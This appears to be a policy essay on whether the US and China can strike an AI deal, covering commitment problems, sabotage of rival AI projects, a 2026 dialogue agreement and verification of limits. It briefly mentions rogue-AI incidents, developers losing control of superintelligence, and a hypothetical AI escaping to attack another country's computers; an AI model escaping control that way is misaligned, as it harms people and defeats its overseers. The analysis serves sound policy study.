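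*How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that China will refuse any deal that leaves it permanently in second place. It proposes offering limits that bind both countries and threatening to throttle trade if China refuses. By the test for concessions, mutual limits reduce what China gives up, and the threat makes refusing worse for China. The threat would work only if it could be sustained despite Chinese retaliation through mineral exports, and if China believed that the throttling would stop once it agreed.

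Support for a slowdown extends beyond Anthropic. In July, employees of several frontier companies issued a statement asking the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, and nearly 1,400 had signed it by mid-September. Fortune (2026) reported that the companies wanted neutral, government-backed rules because a company that slowed down alone would lose ground to less cautious competitors. Fudan University in Shanghai similarly read an earlier Anthropic proposal as a pause that would apply only if well-resourced laboratories in several countries stopped together and could verify that the others had stopped.

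The most ambitious proposal comes from Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. They want the United States and China to lead a coalition whose treaty would limit the size of training runs and ban dangerous research until developers could proceed safely. People could keep using today's safe applications. The researchers base their case on a danger of extinction that both countries share, so it doesn't depend on either country having a lead.

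A blog essay, *America First*, suggests that a treaty may be unnecessary. If Chinese developers advance largely by copying public American models, slowing those models would slow both countries. The role of distillation in Chinese progress gives this idea some support. But Chinese companies also have their own researchers and a growing supply of chips, so they would probably keep improving at a slower pace. The United States could test the idea by holding back a few models, at the risk of losing customers.

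### Why a promise from the stronger side may fail

The political scientist James Fearon explained in 1995 why two governments might fight even though both know a peaceful deal would be better for them. One reason is a commitment problem, in which a deal fails because one side will later have the power and motive to break it. Robert Powell argued in 2006 that large, rapid shifts in power cause many of these failures.

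Suppose two countries share benefits worth 100 a year for ten years, or 1,000 in total. They are equally strong today, so if they fight now, each has a 50 per cent chance of winning everything, and each loses 100 from the war itself. Fighting is therefore worth 0.5 × 1,000 − 100 = 400 to each. An even split gives each 500, so both prefer peace.

Suppose one of them, the leader, will get much more powerful AI after the first year, which will cut its rival's chance of winning a war to 10 per cent. The two will then bargain over the remaining 900. The rival's fallback, its expected payoff from war, will be 0.1 × 900 − 100 = −10, and the leader's will be 0.9 × 900 − 100 = 710. Nash's rule adds half the surplus of 200 to each, which gives the rival 90 and the leader 810. Even if the leader hands over the whole first year's 100 to keep the peace, the rival ends up with 190. Fighting now is worth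 400 to the rival, so it attacks.

The leader would willingly promise an even split for all ten years, because 500 is better than the 400 it expects from war. But once it has the AI, it can break its promise and take 810 of the remaining 900 instead of 450, a gain of 360, and no court can stop it. The rival can foresee this, so the two countries end up in a war that leaves both worse off than the even split would, although neither has misjudged anything.

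In this example, peace is possible only if

V + w<sub>2</sub>F ≥ w<sub>1</sub>(V + F) − c

V is the value at stake in the first year and F the value in later years. The rival's chance of winning a war is w<sub>1</sub> now and w<sub>2</sub> later, and c is what each side loses by fighting one, whether or not it wins. The left side is the most the rival can expect from waiting, and the right side is what it expects from fighting now.

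### When a deal still exists

The formula implies several ways to avoid war. One is a smaller shift in power. If the rival's later chance of winning fell only to one in three, waiting would be worth 100 + 300 = 400, as much as fighting. Another is a higher cost of war. If war cost each side at least 310, the rival would rather accept the poor bargain of 190. Nuclear weapons could easily raise the cost that far, so even a state that expects to fall well behind may not attack.

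A rival that doubts the shift will happen also has more reason to wait. Suppose it thinks the leader may get such powerful AI, and that otherwise the two will stay equal and share the later years evenly. If the leader gives up the first year's 100, the rival does better to wait as long as it puts the chance of the leader getting such AI below about 42 per cent.

A leader can therefore try to limit how strong it becomes instead of promising to treat its rival well later. Suppose an agreement slowed the leader's progress so that the rival's chance of winning a later war stayed at 40 per cent. With an even split in the first year, the rival would get 50 + 360 = 410, slightly more than it expects from war, and the leader would get 590. The leader would keep part of its advantage and still do better than by fighting or by splitting everything evenly. But this works only if the rival can tell that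 the leader is keeping to the limit.

### Would a rival sabotage the leader?

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) predicts that rivals would act before a leader could dominate them. A state that built superintelligence could threaten every other state's survival if it kept control of it, and could endanger everyone, including itself, if it lost control. Rivals would therefore have good reason to disable the project. The paper calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age.

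Their escalation ladder starts with espionage and moves on to covert sabotage, such as spoiling a training run so that the finished model performs poorly. The next steps are open cyberattacks on data centres or their power plants, then physical attacks, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI. They think defence is very difficult. A data centre deep underground would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, might cost several hundred billion dollars, and would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal employees.

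Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state can demand inspections of a leading rival's AI project by threatening to sabotage it, because the leader would rather allow inspections than lose the project. If they are right, much of the bargaining power belongs to the country that is behind. Hendrycks and colleagues also recommend building data centres far from cities and agreeing on which projects count as destabilising, so that no state bombs a data centre that only runs chatbots.

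The first reason a rival might not behave this way is that it may not believe in a decisive lead. To dominate a nuclear power, a country would have to use AI to reduce the expected damage from retaliation to an acceptable level, which would require finding submarines and mobile missiles very reliably. JPMorganChase describes China as betting more on the widespread use of AI, especially in physical systems, than on having the best model. A government that thinks this way has little reason to risk a war over a training run or to make concessions in return for American restraint.

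The rival may also fail to see the lead coming. Other countries can detect a nuclear test because it shakes the ground, but a company can train a dangerous model in the same buildings and on the same chips that it uses to serve customers. If progress comes in small steps, the rival's intelligence agencies may not be able to tell which step matters.

A rival may see the danger and still be unable to stop it. A developer can keep copies of its model weights in several places and move work between data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues compare covert sabotage to Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, but Stuxnet only delayed Iran's programme. They also note that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It didn't do so, and China tested its first bomb in October 1964. So even a state that is much stronger than its rival,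 and strongly tempted to act, may decide the risk is too great.

### Does racing defeat its own purpose?

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept, for the sake of argument, two beliefs of people who want the United States to race. The first is that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and the second is that governments understand this and care above all about survival. They argue that anyone who holds these beliefs should also see a race as extremely dangerous.

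The racing country would face three dangers in turn. Its rivals might attack the project, unless they were unaware of it or thought they could win the race themselves. If the project survived, its developers might lose control of a system assumed to be strong enough to defeat a superpower's army. If they kept control, the few people in charge could use it to end democracy at home. Competition would make the second and third dangers worse, because the developers would have to work quickly and in secret.

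Katzke and Futerman conclude that the countries face a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. The difference depends on how much a country values winning the race. In this table, with made-up numbers, each entry is the payoff to one country:

| This country's choice | The rival holds back | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 4 | 0 |
| Race, if winning is dangerous (trust dilemma) | 3 | 1 |
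| Race, if winning is a prize (prisoner's dilemma) | 5 | 1 |

If winning is worth 5, the country does better by racing, whatever its rival does. If winning is worth only 3, it does better by holding back, but only if it thinks there is more than a 50 per cent chance that the rival will hold back too. At that lower value, an agreement that raises each side's confidence in the other's restraint from 40 to 60 per cent could stop the race without anyone making a sacrifice.

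This argument is logically strong, but it depends on how leaders judge the dangers. A president who trusts the engineers to control the system, and doubts that China would attack, will assign a 5 where Katzke and Futerman assign a 3. They also quote a 2024 essay in which Amodei described an AI lead as a way for democracies to achieve "robust military superiority". They think statements like this give China and Russia good reason to fear an American project.

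*The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) makes a similar criticism of Amodei's September essay, arguing that a large American lead, meant to allow time for safety work, could make China think its chance to act is running out. Bauschard cites a 2025 warning by FP Analytics that Beijing might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI if it thought the United States was close to human-level systems. He accepts that the United States needs to keep up with China but asks what it wants to lead in, since China could have the better robots and factories while an American company has the better model.

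### Showing that a lead will not be abused

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers what the United States could do if it got far ahead in AI. Patell and Guest want it to persuade its adversaries that it would not "trample" them, meaning use AI to threaten their survival. They think this would serve the United States' own interests, because adversaries who feared being trampled might start a preventive war, which would be very damaging for the United States even if it had a good chance of winning.

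They identify two obstacles. The power shift problem is that a signal must remain convincing after the leader becomes much stronger. In the numerical example, the leader gained 360 by breaking its promise, so the threat of losing 100 would not stop it. And if AI makes the economy grow very fast, a penalty that seems enormous today may soon be trivial. The type shift problem is that the leader's intentions may change. The next president may want different things from this one, and the prospect of overwhelming power may change what the people in office want.

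A government can try to overcome these obstacles with costly signals, actions that would be too damaging for a state planning to abuse its power. It can make a public promise, so that breaking its word would damage its reputation. Patell and Guest doubt that this would be enough. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the United States gained from it. Foreign governments usually punish such behaviour in later dealings, but a dominant state might not need to care. A government could also accept a cost at the outset, commit to regular payments, or put down a deposit that it recovers only by behaving well.

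"Foreclosure guarantees", which would make trampling very difficult or impossible, are more powerful. The government might use hardware that prevents models from gaining certain abilities, or give other countries a defence before the danger arises. The best versions depend on technology that does not yet exist. More immediate measures include writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how models should behave, and changing the rules on who in government may use the most powerful systems.

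Patell and Guest admit that none of this would fully reassure an adversary certain that the United States would gain a decisive advantage and would want to use it. They think real adversaries are less certain. To expect the worst, China has to believe that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States is on course to get it, and that the United States would use it to destroy the Chinese state. If China gives each of these a 60 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, the chance of all three is about 22 per cent, well below the 42 per cent at which the rival in the example would fight. China also needs reassurance only until it expects to catch up.

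This is the most hopeful of the three arguments, because the United States only has to lower China's fear somewhat. Its main weakness is that the same measures must convince a government whose officials suspect that American companies and the American state are one. Patell and Guest cite evidence that Chinese military researchers treated Google DeepMind's Go-playing system as an extension of American state power. A Pentagon promise may therefore do little to reassure China if a private company is still boasting about the advantage its models will bring.

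### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

In early June 2026 the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) saw little sign of an AI arms control agreement between the United States and China. China's foreign ministry first responded to Amodei's September essay by dismissing its call for pacing as "fearmongering". Leicht and Singer (2026), in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, attribute this response partly to China's fear that the United States wants to contain its economy. Singer thinks China's position may change if Chinese companies find dangerous behaviour in their own models. President Trump had also indicated that he was not interested in a slowdown.

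Less than two weeks later, the two governments announced an agreement on AI at the end of Xi's visit to Washington. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports the main terms from a White House fact sheet. The two sides would hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next meeting due by November, and set up a channel for communicating about incidents. They also adopted Trump's preferred name for the technology. The fact sheet did not make clear how serious an incident would have to be for the governments to use the channel, or what they would tell each other. According to CBS News, they also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. Analysts saw no major breakthrough but valued the new working groups as a way to stop disputes from escalating.

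The statements from Shenzhen in November dealt with guardrails for AI and keeping humans in military decisions. Presidents Biden and Xi had already agreed in Peru in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Such a promise restricts how armed forces use AI but not how capable the technology becomes. Both governments also give up little by making it, since neither wants software to start a nuclear war.

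Each side gave up time, some secrecy about future accidents, and perhaps some pride. China agreed to discuss a danger its foreign ministry had just played down. The United States accepted China as an equal partner in talks on a technology it believes it leads. Neither promised to train smaller models, use fewer chips or let the other inspect its laboratories. The American chip restrictions of November show that Washington did not treat the talks as a reason to restrain its chip policy.

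Agreements that require little sacrifice can still lead to more demanding ones. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in June 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests that August. But the first treaty limiting their long-range missiles took another nine years.

### Did capability or fear bring them to the table?

Nash's rule suggests one way to tell these explanations apart. Suppose an AI agreement is worth 100, and without it each country would have 30. They split the surplus of 40 equally and get 50 each. If a shared danger reduces both fallbacks to 10, the surplus grows to 80, but each still gets 50. If an American lead reduces only China's fallback to 10, the United States gets 60 and China 40. A shared danger therefore makes an agreement more valuable without favouring either side, while a lead should produce better terms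 for the leader.

The September terms look equal, and the incident channel addresses accidents rather than the balance of power. Both points fit an agreement driven by shared danger better than one won through a lead in AI. Before the meeting, the Center for American Progress cited accelerating development and recent incidents with rogue AI as reasons to talk, though it did not expect a treaty. But the agreement cannot settle the question, because it requires so little of either side. Both leaders wanted a successful summit, and a hotline is easy to announce.

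The two explanations also overlap. The incidents that worried people came from very capable American models, so American capability helped create the danger. That might have made China keener to talk, but it is not the same as leverage. Both countries had a reason to discuss safety, and China could reasonably expect the United States to make most of the changes.

Fear of AI could even work against the leader if its rival is less afraid. If the United States worried more than China about losing control, its fallback might be 10 while China's stayed at 30. China would then get 60 and could demand better chips in return for limits. American executives who publicly plead for a slowdown may be right about the danger and still lead China to demand more. Keeping export controls, as Amodei insists, would prevent the United States from trading chips for limits, but would leave it with less to offer.

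Some analysts therefore want a longer lead before any serious bargaining. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, favour extending the American lead both to buy time for safety and to increase leverage. A longer lead would help if China came to fear falling further behind more than it resented the controls. It could also strengthen the suspicion that the real aim of pacing is containment. The best evidence for their approach would be a Chinese offer to accept inspections in return for eased controls, but China has made no such offer in public.

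### Could anyone verify the limits?

Verification would help with the commitment problem by letting each side see that the other's strength was not growing too fast, and with the trust dilemma by raising each side's confidence that the other was holding back. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* argues that suitable tools could let both countries slow down without naively trusting each other. Leicht and Singer are more cautious about how ready such tools are, and Singer calls the science of verification nascent.

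How hard it would be depends on what the parties agree to limit:

| Limit | What inspectors could check | How a country could cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Number of advanced chips | Factory output, deliveries, power use and counts on site | Use smuggled chips or hidden sites |
| Size of training runs | Records of what large groups of chips are doing | Split the work up, or disguise it as serving customers |
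| AI doing AI research | Laboratory records and staff, through resident evaluators | Call the research ordinary product development |
| Humans in military decisions | Very little, apart from written rules and exercises | Change the software in a crisis |
| Reporting of incidents | Whether reports match what the other side has seen | Keep quiet about incidents that stay inside the laboratory |

Experts disagree about how visible a dangerous AI project would be. Katzke and Futerman expected one to be separate from the wider economy and easy to distinguish from civilian AI. Verification has worked in the past under those conditions. Anthropic, quoted by the Council on Foreign Relations, says that training runs "are far easier to conceal than missile silos", that they use general-purpose inputs, and that the incentive to cheat is enormous. Developments since 2024 favour Anthropic's view. The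 companies closest to automated AI research also sell models to millions of customers, often from the same data centres. A separate government project on the scale of the Manhattan Project would be easier to spot, but a dangerous system could be built without one.

Counting chips is the most practical starting point, but a cap on chips would not stop capability from growing. Suppose better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given result every year. A country with a fixed 100 units could then do what would have required 400 units two years earlier. The cap would have to shrink over time, or the parties would have to restrict research as well. Scher and colleagues propose restricting both chips and research. Scher acknowledged in a talk on the treaty, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, that it would be difficult to distinguish harmless research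 from dangerous research.

Resident evaluators could see much more than satellites can. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside some banks, but a bank and its supervisor answer to the same government. Beijing would have to let foreigners, or Chinese evaluators whom Washington trusted, into laboratories that hold commercial and military secrets. The evaluators might also learn where a project was easiest to sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI inspectors could examine a laboratory's code and report only whether it complied, and tamper-proof chips might provide similar answers. Both sides would then need to trust the software or the chips.

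Inspectors also have to find cheating early enough for other governments to respond. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran therefore aimed to keep the country at least a year away from having enough material for a bomb. Suppose inspectors need four months to discover a secret AI project and governments need three more to respond. An AI agreement is fairly safe if the cheater needs a year to gain a decisive advantage, but if AI-driven research cuts that to six months, the response comes too late. The verification system itself also takes time to build, and Anthropic has noted that earlier ones took decades.

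Enforcing the treaty could again involve the threat of sabotage. In the talk, Scher considered sanctions and the destruction of infrastructure as possible penalties for breaking it. A coalition that bombed an illegal data centre would be acting much like the rivals in *Superintelligence Strategy*, but with agreed rules and better evidence. Those rules might make an attack less likely to start a wider war, but a nuclear-armed violator could still retaliate.

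The Institute for Progress thinks some preparation is worthwhile even though the size of the danger is uncertain, and recommends using the US–China dialogue to prepare for verification. The incident channel could provide an early test of each government's honesty. If an AI system in one country escapes and attacks computers in the other, the victims may notice before any official message arrives. Each government could then check the other's reports against what it already knows, before either has to rely on inspections for its security.
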